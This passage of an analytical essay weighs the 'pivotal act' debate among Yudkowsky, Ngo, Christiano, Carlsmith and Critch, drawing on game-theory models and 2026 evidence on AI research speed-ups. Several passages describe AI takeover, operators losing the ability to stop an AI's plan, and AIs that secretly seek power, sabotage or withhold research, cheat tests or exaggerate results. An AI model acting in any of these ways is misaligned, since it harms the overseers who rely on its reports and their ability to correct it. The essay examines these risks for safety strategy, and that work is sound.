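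In the same discussion, Yudkowsky did not count destroying every chip factory instead as pivotal. He said that a generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let them build an AGI on the old chips, and the world would not obviously be better off. His critic replied that if AGI would otherwise kill us within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give us five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

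The critic is right that a ten-year delay would be an enormous gain, but better software could make the delay much shorter. Suppose the first AGI would have needed a tenth of the world's chips, and the act destroyed the factories along with 99% of the chips. The remaining chips would have a tenth of the computing power required. If that requirement halves every three months, they would be enough after ten months. If it halves every 15 months, the rate Yudkowsky used in 2021, they would be enough after about four years. Software would probably improve more slowly in a world with so few chips, but ten years looks optimistic unless the act also restrained research.

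A delay also helps only if people use it to solve alignment well enough to build more powerful AIs safely, or to set up institutions that can keep everyone from building them without relying on the first team. Researchers might find alignment harder without large computers to experiment on. As with an agreement between governments, the delay has to last as long as this work takes, so someone who expects the work to take five years could settle for a less drastic act than an indefinite ban.

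Even an indefinite ban might leave little time, because the pressure to hurry can come from inside the project. In one thought experiment from the later debate, an AI with the approval of the United Nations Security Council stops all competing projects and lets a worldwide vote decide the goal of its more powerful successor, which has to be launched soon for internal reasons. All but one of the proposed goals are good, but nobody has noticed that the remaining one would lead humanity to die out gently over a few dozen generations. Even with no rival projects left, the voters could choose that goal because they ran out of time to check it.

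One reader objected that an act that does not gain ample time is not a pivotal act. Another pointed out that Arbital's definition requires only a large improvement in our prospects, which this AI does provide. Either way, the people in charge would have to resist the temptation to move on too early. They would control the only powerful AI in the world while patients waited for cures that a stronger one might find and governments demanded a share of control. They might also doubt that they could keep their position for long, which would give them a reason to use it while they had it.

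## Could an AI too weak to be dangerous do the job?

An AI that can melt the world's GPUs can also kill everyone if its builders align it badly. Any team would rather use a passively safe AI, which is too weak to do great harm whatever goes wrong with it. According to the no-weak-act premise, such an AI could not stop the team's rivals. If the premise is false, people might survive without having to align a dangerous AGI on the first try.

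### The dilemma

Yudkowsky defends the premise with a dilemma. For any act that would stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI, either people could carry it out by themselves or they could not.

If people could carry out a pivotal act themselves, they could do it now, without waiting for AI. They have not, Yudkowsky argues, because rival developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them. If people can't carry out the act, the AI has to work out something they could not. He thinks an AI that can do this for a problem as large as stopping every AGI project on Earth is too capable to be safe.

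In a conversation with Yudkowsky on 8 September 2021, Ngo asked about AIs that write only a short, high-level plan and leave people to carry it out. Yudkowsky said he could already build a very safe one, and typed a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" An AI's plan helps only if people could not have written it themselves, and to find such a plan the AI would have to understand a lot about how the world works. He thinks an AI with that understanding could also find plans that kill us.

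He did not think an AI slightly more capable than people would be enough either. It would have to be noticeably better than us at engineering tiny machines; otherwise he would be gathering the smartest people he could find and doing the job with them. The only world-saving task he could think of for a mind barely smarter than a human was building a fully aligned AI, but people could trust it with that task only if it were already aligned.

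By 2022 he was saying that nobody had named a pivotal weak act because none exists. The failed search is some evidence for this, but few people had been looking, and only for a few years.

### Red cars and blue cars

The second half of the dilemma assumes that an AI can't be very good at one useful task and bad at everything dangerous. Yudkowsky illustrates this with red and blue cars. Training tends to find the simplest method that works, and the simplest way to drive a red car doesn't depend on its color, so a system that learns it can also drive a blue car if anything directs it to. Yudkowsky accepts that someone who understood AI well enough could build a driver that couldn't handle blue cars, but he doesn't expect the first driver anyone builds to be like that.

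His main evidence is human history. Our ancestors did well by chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the brains that were good at this turned out to be capable of building nuclear reactors, even though nothing in our ancestors' lives had rewarded them for doing so.

Ngo thought humans were a misleading example. Our ancestors had to compete for power, so their descendants naturally want it. Genes also carry too little information to pass on much knowledge, so each child has to relearn nearly everything, which favours an all-purpose learner. An AI trained on mathematics or science faces much less of either pressure. He pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do several kinds of reasoning without pursuing goals much.

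Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what it takes to prove a theorem will imagine the skill as more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo said that ignorance also misleads in the other direction, because we tend to lump abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be quicker to assume that any creature that can see can also hear. Ignorance therefore gives no reason to favour either side, and the answer depends on how real AIs develop.

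AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, is a real exception to the pattern. It predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and it does nothing else. Yudkowsky said that a successor to AlphaFold might design tiny machines just as safely if that were the same kind of problem, though he did not believe it was. Still, he called it one of the more plausible miracles that an AI might master the design of such machines by accumulating shallow patterns, without learning enough about the wider world to notice the people in it.

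The leading models since then have been much more general than AlphaFold. The same model writes software, proves theorems and finds security flaws, as the comparison with cars would suggest. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 closely fits that comparison, since OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and the skills worked on a real company outside the test. These models had clearly learned to do harm, but they were nowhere near able to kill everyone.

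Ngo also wondered whether the amount of dangerous thinking matters. He suggested that training might produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing tiny machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators.

Soares added an argument that does not depend on the AI's goals. A plan that reliably steers history has to include ways around whatever obstacles come up. Operators who change their minds are one such obstacle, so the better the plan works, the harder it may be for them to stop it. This is a good reason to fear a plan nobody can follow in detail, but it applies much less to an AI that does many small jobs whose results people can check.

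### Four candidates

Yudkowsky was most open to an AI that only proves mathematical theorems. A computer can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI or even read what it writes. He thought a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorising huge numbers of proof patterns and searching hard. He said humanity would have a plausible way to survive if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for one such proof. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop a rival.

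Arbital describes an extreme case, an AI so tightly sealed off that it can only prove theorems people chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This leaves the AI very little chance to influence anyone, but nobody has found a way to save the world with it. Arbital says that if a reader thought of one, MIRI would make this kind of AI a high research priority.

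The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 tested part of this. Arbital had listed such a proof among the achievements that are not pivotal. In his written debate with Ngo, which continued in late September 2021, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with the idea that an AI might prove it before the world ends. He was less comfortable with an AI that designs tiny machines, and thought it no coincidence that only the AI that designs machines has a path to pivotal impact. He was right on both counts, since the proof did not end the world or stop any AGI project.

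But Claude, the model behind the proof, is much more general than the narrow theorem prover that Yudkowsky and Ngo had discussed. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world if it had been trained only on subjects like mathematics, and he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo expected AIs to surpass people at proving theorems, programming and many office jobs while they were still far from general intelligence. A general-purpose model has now helped solve a problem that had been open since 1859, and it has not destroyed the world, which is an outcome neither of them quite described.

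Ngo's own favourite was alignment research, which Yudkowsky considered even more dangerous than designing tiny machines. They worked out three ways in which science is harder to make safe than proving theorems:

- People have to understand and judge the result, because a computer can't check it for them.
- The AI has to form theories about the real world, so it has to model the real world.
- It often has to think up experiments, which means planning how to bring about particular events.

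Yudkowsky accepted that an AI would be less dangerous if it only analysed data that people had collected, such as the output of a particle collider, but he could not think of a pivotal act that needed only this kind of analysis.

Ngo then suggested relying on a short attention span, with an AI that is very good at experiments lasting a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing over a week or a month, because nobody trained it to keep track for that long. Yudkowsky thought this was an obvious precaution but not a reliable one. He recalled a language model that had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled passages of about 4,000.

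The AIs of late 2026 are a little like the one Ngo imagined. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would manage a 40-hour working week in about two months, a month's work in under ten months and a year's work in under two years, so a plan that relies on AIs being unable to sustain long tasks would have to be carried out quickly.

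The third candidate was to monitor all AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could trust each other. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would agree to this. He also objected that the AI "isn't doing much work here", so people could already set up the monitoring if it were possible.

However, an AI could make a better inspector than a person. Neither government would let the other's experts read its most valuable code, because experts remember what they read. An AI inspector could read the code and report only whether it broke the agreed rules, and the hosts could then delete the inspector. It might need no more skill than a good engineer. Each government would still have to satisfy itself that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and both would have to want an agreement. But if mistrust is preventing an agreement, a fairly weak AI could remove an obstacle that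 people cannot remove by themselves.

Ngo's last candidate was an AI that would produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger, to scare world leaders into holding back progress. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation and said it was just about the worst domain to try to align. That would be true of an AI that writes whatever speech will move a president most. But a demonstration that other people can repeat is different, because leaders would be persuaded by the result, not by the AI's skill with words. The AI would only have to misbehave in a way that everyone can see, which doesn't require it to be brilliant.

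The break-in at Hugging Face was an accidental demonstration of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers spent 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, and growth sped up significantly after the company responded to the break-in. Ngo expected something like this in 2021, when he wrote that the case for alignment would get much stronger as people discovered more compelling examples of misalignment. Critch's proposal that laboratories show outsiders what their AIs can do relies on the same effect. But one company reassigning researchers is a much smaller response than governments stopping everyone, and OpenAI later released a stronger model in November.

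### Speed, scale and degrees of danger

The first half of the dilemma assumes that people could do now whatever they could do in principle. But a task might require no superhuman ideas and still be impossible today because it would take a million skilled people a century. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes creating fifty researchers who run as software at 10,000 times normal speed. They are no cleverer than they were before, but creating them counts as pivotal because together they do 500,000 years of work each calendar year. Although it takes a powerful AI to create them in that example, it implies that enough work of ordinary human quality can change the outcome.

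Yudkowsky could answer that a huge amount of human-quality thinking is dangerous too. A million copies of an AI engineer might be able to take over together even if no single copy could, so the scale that makes them useful might also make them unsafe. The risk depends partly on how people organise the work. Copies that each test one piece of software, and can pass on only results that people inspect, have less opportunity to conspire than copies that run a company together.

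The harm an AI can do depends on how capable it is, what it can reach, who is watching it and how well the world can defend itself. In the second half of the dilemma, however, danger is all or nothing. A model that could escape from a careless laboratory might be unable to escape from a careful one. Such a model would not be passively safe, but it would be much less risky than an AGI that can redesign the world's machinery.

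If humanity faced a 60% risk of catastrophe, and using such a model for a year halved that risk but added a 2% risk of its own, the total would fall to about 31%. Rejecting the model because it isn't perfectly safe would then be a mistake. Yudkowsky would object that nothing so safe could halve the risk. He could hardly object to the gamble itself, since he says he would accept an AGI with almost a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

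The premise also covers only single acts. None of Ngo's candidates would stop every rival by itself, but trusted inspectors could make an agreement easier to reach, frightening demonstrations could make leaders want one, and better alignment methods could reduce the danger from anyone who kept building. Arbital's warning about strained arguments applies here too. A theorem prover would advance mathematics, which can help alignment research, but the effect on our chances would probably be small. This objection is strong when AI contributes a little, but it fails if AI does most of the world's alignment research.

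### Useful before it is deadly?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to make a large difference to alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, including the possibility that AIs will seize power abruptly. But he thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided and leads people who look for one to unrealistic pictures of what laboratories should do. He argues that aligned AIs could reduce the risk without any single decisive act. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy", or easy gains nobody has taken yet, that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already repaired the world's software and made the most profitable inventions, a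 later AI will find fewer computers to hijack and less money to make.

Christiano expects AIs to begin by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing improvements. They would do this in a small way long before they could double the pace of AI research, and he thinks that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He expects developers to train AIs on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine their skills in large projects that start with many people and gradually need fewer. He doesn't expect one AI to invent tiny machines on its own. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody can practise safely for a task as large as a pivotal act, but if Christiano is right about these projects, AIs can practise on the parts of such a task.

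He concedes two points that weaken his case. AI might go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, leaving little time to use AIs that are helpful but not yet deadly. And if people fail to solve alignment, it isn't obvious that AIs will succeed.

He and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether people could check an AI's alignment research. Christiano says that in virtually every field it is much easier to check an answer than to find one. Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't tell a good alignment proposal from a fatal one. They may be thinking of different kinds of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental from conceptual alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). The experimental kind is ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. People check the conceptual kind mainly by thinking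 about it, and this doesn't seem to work very well, since experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

Carlsmith wants a huge effort to use AI labour to improve the world's ability to handle alignment, which he calls "AI for AI safety". The first goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the AI researcher and get its help. It might also be possible to build the AI researcher before anyone can build an aligned superintelligence. He would begin by automating experimental research and use the results to find better ways of checking conceptual research.

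He describes many ways this could fail. The AIs might secretly want power, and sabotage their research or hold back their best work. Even AIs with no such plans might write what pleases their judges, or cheat on tests. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on. A laboratory might also have an AI that can do the research well, but give it too little computing power or time.

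Carlsmith expects any AI that could take control from humanity to be capable of expert-level alignment research. Yudkowsky makes roughly the converse claim, that any AI capable of saving us could also kill us. Both can be true, in which case the two abilities arrive at about the same time. Carlsmith's plan could therefore work even if the no-weak-act premise is true. He is prepared to use AIs that would be dangerous if they turned against us, as long as people can keep them honest or catch them when they aren't. These AIs would not be passively safe, but using them is less frightening than asking a superintelligence to melt the world's GPUs.

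Even a method that fully solved alignment would leave the danger from careless rivals, unless it was practical enough for nearly everyone to adopt or let careful developers build AIs strong enough to contain whatever a careless one produced. Christiano suspected that the real disagreement was over whether anyone can make an aligned AI that keeps up with unaligned ones. He thought Yudkowsky doubted this and would do better to argue for that position directly than to speculate about what a pivotal act requires.

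### What the AIs of 2026 can do

AI may have come close to Christiano's milestone of doubling the pace of AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic develops its models and published a report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. People still run the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (recursive self-improvement), METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace by roughly 70%. The true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version.

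So far, this supports Christiano against Yudkowsky, because AI has become extremely useful for research without killing anyone. But Christiano's argument depends on AI helping alignment research as much as it helps make AI more powerful, and the evidence for that is weaker.

Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat skilled people at METR's coding and optimisation tasks, which a computer can score. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a routine part of safety research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is probably the closest of METR's tests to conceptual alignment research. Developers can train an AI heavily on tasks that a computer can score, and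 such tasks make up much of the work of making AI more powerful.

But some research work, such as choosing a new direction, has no quick test of success, so it is harder to train an AI to do it well, as Newsroom America notes. OpenAI still describes people as a core part of its AI research.

Carlsmith's worry about checking has a practical side, because an AI might also overstate its results. Its developer could catch an exaggerated claim about how well a new training method worked by measuring the gain, but there might be no such measurement for the safety of a new alignment method, and people could discover the exaggeration only after relying on the method.

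Results from inside the laboratories are more modest than METR's 27 hours suggests. OpenAI estimates that its agents, models that work through a task on their own, finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October. That implies a time horizon of about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's best, although the two organisations measured different tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is far messier than the tests, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. However, OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% in March.

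There are no comparable results for alignment research as a whole. The 77% increase at OpenAI measures how much work its researchers put in, not how much AI contributed or what the researchers discovered. OpenAI is aiming to have a model by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

All this suggests that an AI can be useful without being deadly, and that today's AIs are in that range. AIs that couldn't kill everyone can now do a great deal of research. But so far these AIs have done more to speed up the race than to make it safer, and nobody has used one to stop a rival. So nobody has yet refuted the no-weak-act premise as it applies to single acts. The argument for a pivotal act needs a stronger premise, that no combination of weaker measures would be enough either. The evidence for that is much thinner, because people have had AIs this capable for only a few months.

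The gap also has to last long enough for people to use it. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one participant points out that it may be hard to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but is not yet far more competent than people, because the same progress leads straight to superintelligence. Rodriguez makes a similar point about Anthropic, where each model helps build the next one sooner and leaves less time to check that it is safe. Five developers caught up with GPT-5 in nine months, so if a laboratory stayed at a useful level for two years to put its AIs to work on alignment, its rivals would probably pass that level long before the two years were up, unless they also agreed to wait.

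## Must one laboratory act alone?

A laboratory that stops at a useful level of AI loses its lead unless its rivals wait too, so somebody may have to make them wait. Yudkowsky assigns this job to whoever has the first aligned AGI. Andrew Critch thinks that a much larger group should do it, and that a laboratory does harm just by planning to do it alone.

### The step Critch rejects

By April 2022 Critch had heard the case for acting alone from dozens of people. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he reduced it to three lines:

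1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully.
2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but the group allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

He accepts the first line. In the second he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows", and that change accounts for most of his disagreement. Even if somebody must stop the other projects, it doesn't follow that the company with the AGI must do it. Long before it has an AGI, the company will probably develop abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

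Critch thinks humanity should have a quick way to disable hardware if an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning and building that capability, much as someone who wants their country to have an army might object to its software companies raising their own.

Critch doesn't explain why the outsiders would act. The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how a demonstration would lead governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI when they had not even banned gain-of-function research, the example Soares later used. Another commenter expected impressive demonstrations to produce far more pressure to build AI than to regulate it, and asked Critch to name three of the "many viable options" for regulation he had said existed.

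We have one good reason to expect more from governments on AI than on viruses. As a third commenter pointed out, states also want to survive, and an AI that could overthrow a government threatens it more directly than a laboratory virus does. Wentworth later conceded that he should lose some credit as a forecaster because the world had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more powerful AI, though he still expected no ban. By December 2026 outsiders had responded to the evidence with several serious proposals, but no government had stopped a project.

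### Harm before anyone acts

Critch's other argument would matter even if governments were hard to persuade. Before it has an AGI, a laboratory planning a pivotal act has to spend years hiring people willing to carry out the act, or at least to tolerate it. The plan affects everyone around the laboratory during those years.

People with such an adversarial attitude would find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions would stop wanting to work with them. Inside the laboratory, a feeling of "us against the world" is hard to keep up as unfamiliar staff arrive and others leave for competitors. Colleagues might suspect anyone who questioned the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good, because they might also leave with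 a copy of the AGI and use it against their employer.

If the team did get a powerful AI, the team would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut the team down. The competitors would probably have heard about the plan from former employees. They would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and would want their own ideas about alignment to prevail, so they would race harder and take more risks.

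A laboratory can't avoid this objection by choosing a nonviolent act. Critch counts an action as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples include an AGI-generated mass media campaign to get competitors shut down by legal means.

One commenter doubted that the intention would make the race much worse, since companies already have plenty of reasons to race. Critch observed in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts, and they have raced hard anyway. The same commenter argued that once a laboratory had an aligned AGI, the laboratory's attitude would hardly matter, because the AGI would persuade it to drop a bad act or carry out a good one. Rivals could foresee this, so they would fear the first AGI whatever its owners intended. But an AGI that gives sound and honest advice about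 world politics is aligned in a much stronger sense than one that completes a task without killing everyone. The damage inside the laboratory would also come years before anyone could ask the AGI for advice.

Wentworth accepted that the intention to act alone causes problems, but he wanted Critch to consider whether it reduces the chance of extinction more than planning to act with others. He thought a team that aimed to act alone would be "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed, even after everyone else had reacted. That means at least a hundred times more likely, so a joint effort would have at most a 1% chance of success if the lone laboratory were certain to succeed, and at most 0.1% if the laboratory had a 10% chance. Anyone who gives governments better odds than that has to reject his claim.

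Another commenter questioned whether acting alone is easier. After the team destroyed the GPUs, every government on Earth would be its enemy and would start rebuilding them. The team would have to defeat the governments' armies, take over the governments, or persuade them to cooperate. An act that worked would in effect make the team a world government, and the commenter did not think this was obviously easier than convincing existing governments. Wentworth suggested that propaganda from an AGI might avoid angering governments, but the commenter counted that as another way of taking them over.

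### Does the power to stop a rival make racing more attractive?

*Claim*, a short forum post, uses a simple game to argue that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive a race to AGI. Two equally capable laboratories each decide whether to race. In one version of the game, the winner can stop the loser. In the other, it can't, so if both race, both build an AGI, and each AGI brings its own risk of catastrophe.

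Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose a catastrophe costs each laboratory 100 points, being first to build a safe AGI is worth 25, and having the rival build it first is worth 5. If neither races, both score 0. Each AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average scores are then:

| | Winner can stop the loser | Winner can't stop the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −19.5 each | −43.7 each |
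| Only one races | −12.5 for the racer, −26.5 for the other | −12.5 for the racer, −26.5 for the other |
| Neither races | 0 each | 0 each |

If the winner can't stop the loser, each laboratory does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, because joining a race would add a second dangerous AGI and raise the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 51%. If the winner can stop the loser, the world gets only one AGI however many laboratories race. A laboratory whose rival is racing then faces the 30% risk anyway, and joining gives it a chance of winning. So each laboratory will race if it expects its rival to, although both would prefer that neither raced.

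The author did not check the results carefully, but the main one is right. When the winner can stop the loser, racing is always the best response to a rival who races. When the winner can't, this is true only if the risk is small enough (below about 9% with these numbers). The post wrongly says that if the winner can stop the loser, mutual restraint could not survive even a tiny chance that somebody slips and races. When the risk is above 20% in this example, a laboratory that is almost sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too. A pivotal act therefore makes restraint depend on trust but doesn't rule it out.

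The game also partly supports Yudkowsky when the laboratories believe the risk is low. At a risk of 5%, both laboratories race in either version, and a winner that stops the loser cuts the chance of catastrophe from nearly 10% to 5%. The prospect of a pivotal act makes things worse only when the risk is high *and the laboratories know it*. If the true risk is 30% but both believe it is 5%, they will race regardless, and it is better if the winner can stop the loser. Yudkowsky's reckless developers fit this case, but the executives who publicly asked for a slowdown in 2026 fit it less well.

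This game treats the risk as fixed, but a real laboratory can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

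Suppose there are *n* teams, capability varies evenly between 0 and *µ*, and nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is *seε*/*µ*. Its expected loss is *ε*/*n*, because it wins one time in *n* and is then *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

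A laboratory that is known to be planning to destroy its rivals' hardware raises *e*, because losing to it becomes worse. With *µ* set to 1, so that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
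| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Critch's worry about rivals could therefore be serious, depending on how hostile they already are. For two teams that don't know each other's capability, raising enmity from 0.95 to 1 adds only about three percentage points. One commenter hoped that teams with good intentions would not race, since each should be happy for the other to succeed, which would put enmity near zero. But Critch expects laboratories to disagree about which approach to alignment is safe, and a team that thinks its rival's method will fail has a reason to want to finish first.

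The model also raises a problem for Critch, who wants laboratories to show outsiders what their AIs can do. In the table, disaster is more likely when everyone knows how capable the teams are, because a leader with a close competitor feels pressed to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues count only disasters that the winner causes, so their model can measure the harm of hostility before the first AGI but leaves out the danger from later AGIs, which is the whole reason for a pivotal act.

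A larger prize also makes restraint harder to sustain in models of a race between countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*, and if either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. If (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is also stable, provided that each country trusts the other. The gap between *A* and *B* is wider if the winner shuts the loser down. If *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 10, widening the gap from 20 to 50 makes restraint unstable.

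There is less agreement about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it can't once a winner-takes-all race is under way. The catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect a country's choice between going first and going second. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country can remove the risk from its own project by pausing, and find that a bad enough catastrophe makes a mutual pause stable. The results differ largely because the papers make different assumptions about whether waiting makes anyone safer. In both papers, a smaller advantage for the winner helps, and Tan recommends that the winner share the prize.

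A commenter on Critch's April post had sketched such a deal. Developers would sign a contract to stop their projects if the creator of the first AGI asked them to, and in return the creator would treat them well. The creator would then need to stop only those who refused to cooperate.

### A pivotal process

In June 2022 Critch agreed that humanity has to change course, and called the change a pivotal outcome. Instead of a pivotal act, he wanted many people and institutions to bring it about through separate steps, which he called a pivotal process.

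Critch's example is an "AI immune system", which would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure and add a network of devices that can physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices, others made them, and various governments installed them in their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that such a system would be enough, and admits that it would need many more details and improvements.

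He agrees with Yudkowsky's claim, which he quotes, that no weak AI could stop every rival. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that if any single actor strong enough to change the world is dangerous, it is better not to rely on one. He thinks a process would be safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, although it takes more coordination, because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like "villains" (Wentworth's word) or alarm everyone else by planning to transform the world alone.

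Yudkowsky had already responded to the April post. He said that Critch's proposal that humanity develop a means of emergency shutdown sounded "obviously impossible in real life". If Critch could make it happen, Yudkowsky said, he would be amazed and would change how he talked about pivotal acts. He suggested starting with a ban on gain-of-function research, which should be vastly simpler. Until then, he considered the proposal a "fairytale" about what people wouldn't need to do in a brighter world. Critch answered that an observer outside the universe might bet as Yudkowsky did, and that he might do so himself from that position, but that giving up on mainstream institutions wasn't productive.

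When the June post appeared, Yudkowsky attacked the example itself. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software. He asked what violence the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices and monitor every computer would use against countries that refused monitoring. He also asked whether it would send drones to kill political leaders who objected, who would control the drones, and how anyone could be sure the dictatorship would stay friendly. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be open about how scary such plans are. He argued that a vague plan sounds less scary, but nobody can judge whether it really is less scary until its author makes it more specific.

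These are fair questions. For devices to be able to disable any suspicious computer, somebody must watch nearly all computers and overrule their owners, and somebody must decide what happens to a country that refuses. But that doesn't mean the system needs a dictatorship. Governments could each control the devices on their own soil under common rules and put pressure on countries that stayed out, as they have done with nuclear weapons. A laboratory that stopped every AGI project would need just as much surveillance and coercion, with far fewer people in charge. Yudkowsky's reply shows that Critch's alternative is frightening too, but it doesn't show that a laboratory would do better.

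The example also has technical problems. Nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI reliably. In the discussion, an engineer argued that good design could greatly limit hacking, for example by having many separate machines watch the traffic and send only simple, fixed messages to a central computer. The engineer admitted that this would not help if the detector failed to recognise the AI. Another commenter replied that a detector that reacts quickly will shut down harmless computers, while one that reacts slowly will miss a rogue AI. To avoid both errors, the commenter said, the builders would have to get the detector right once and never change it, or keep updating it and so give an AI more opportunities to hack it. The engineer had also asked what a system in the United States would do about a suspected AI in China or Russia. A single laboratory would face the same technical problems, and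 would have no one in the Chinese or Russian government to contact.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI said people should choose a pivotal process if it turned out to be the most likely way to succeed, but he objected to ruling out pivotal acts. He expected that something sudden and local would be necessary, and that extra steps and committees would hide a plan's flaws and slow down the most careful project when it had little time. He argued that caution makes a project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may make it more likely that somebody else will.

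He also worried about stigma. If there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, people who refuse to discuss one leave themselves unprepared. This is a good argument against a taboo on research and debate, but a weaker reply to Critch's main complaint, which concerns laboratories that adopt the plan. People can study what a pivotal act would take without any AGI developer intending to perform one.

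Bensinger estimated that if humanity survives, there is a roughly 2–5% chance that a pivotal process will be how it does so. Another commenter gave the same range for acts planned as pivotal, and thought the concept leads people to overlook small changes that add up, such as a process that makes a fifth of AI developers take safety seriously each year. The commenter traced the disagreement partly to how smoothly each side expects AI to develop and partly to how likely each thinks disaster is by default, since people who are nearly sure of disaster are more willing to gamble. Bensinger disagreed that a pivotal act is a gamble, comparing it to a specific key for a specific lock.

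### Could governments back the act?

Critch also posted *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter said the biggest crux was whether institutions can be persuaded. The commenter said supporters of pivotal acts picture a world in which they fear AGI and most organisations don't. Telling supporters that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care, the commenter argued, and "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. On this view, supporters are more pessimistic than Critch about what evidence can achieve, but they aren't making the logical mistake he accuses them of.

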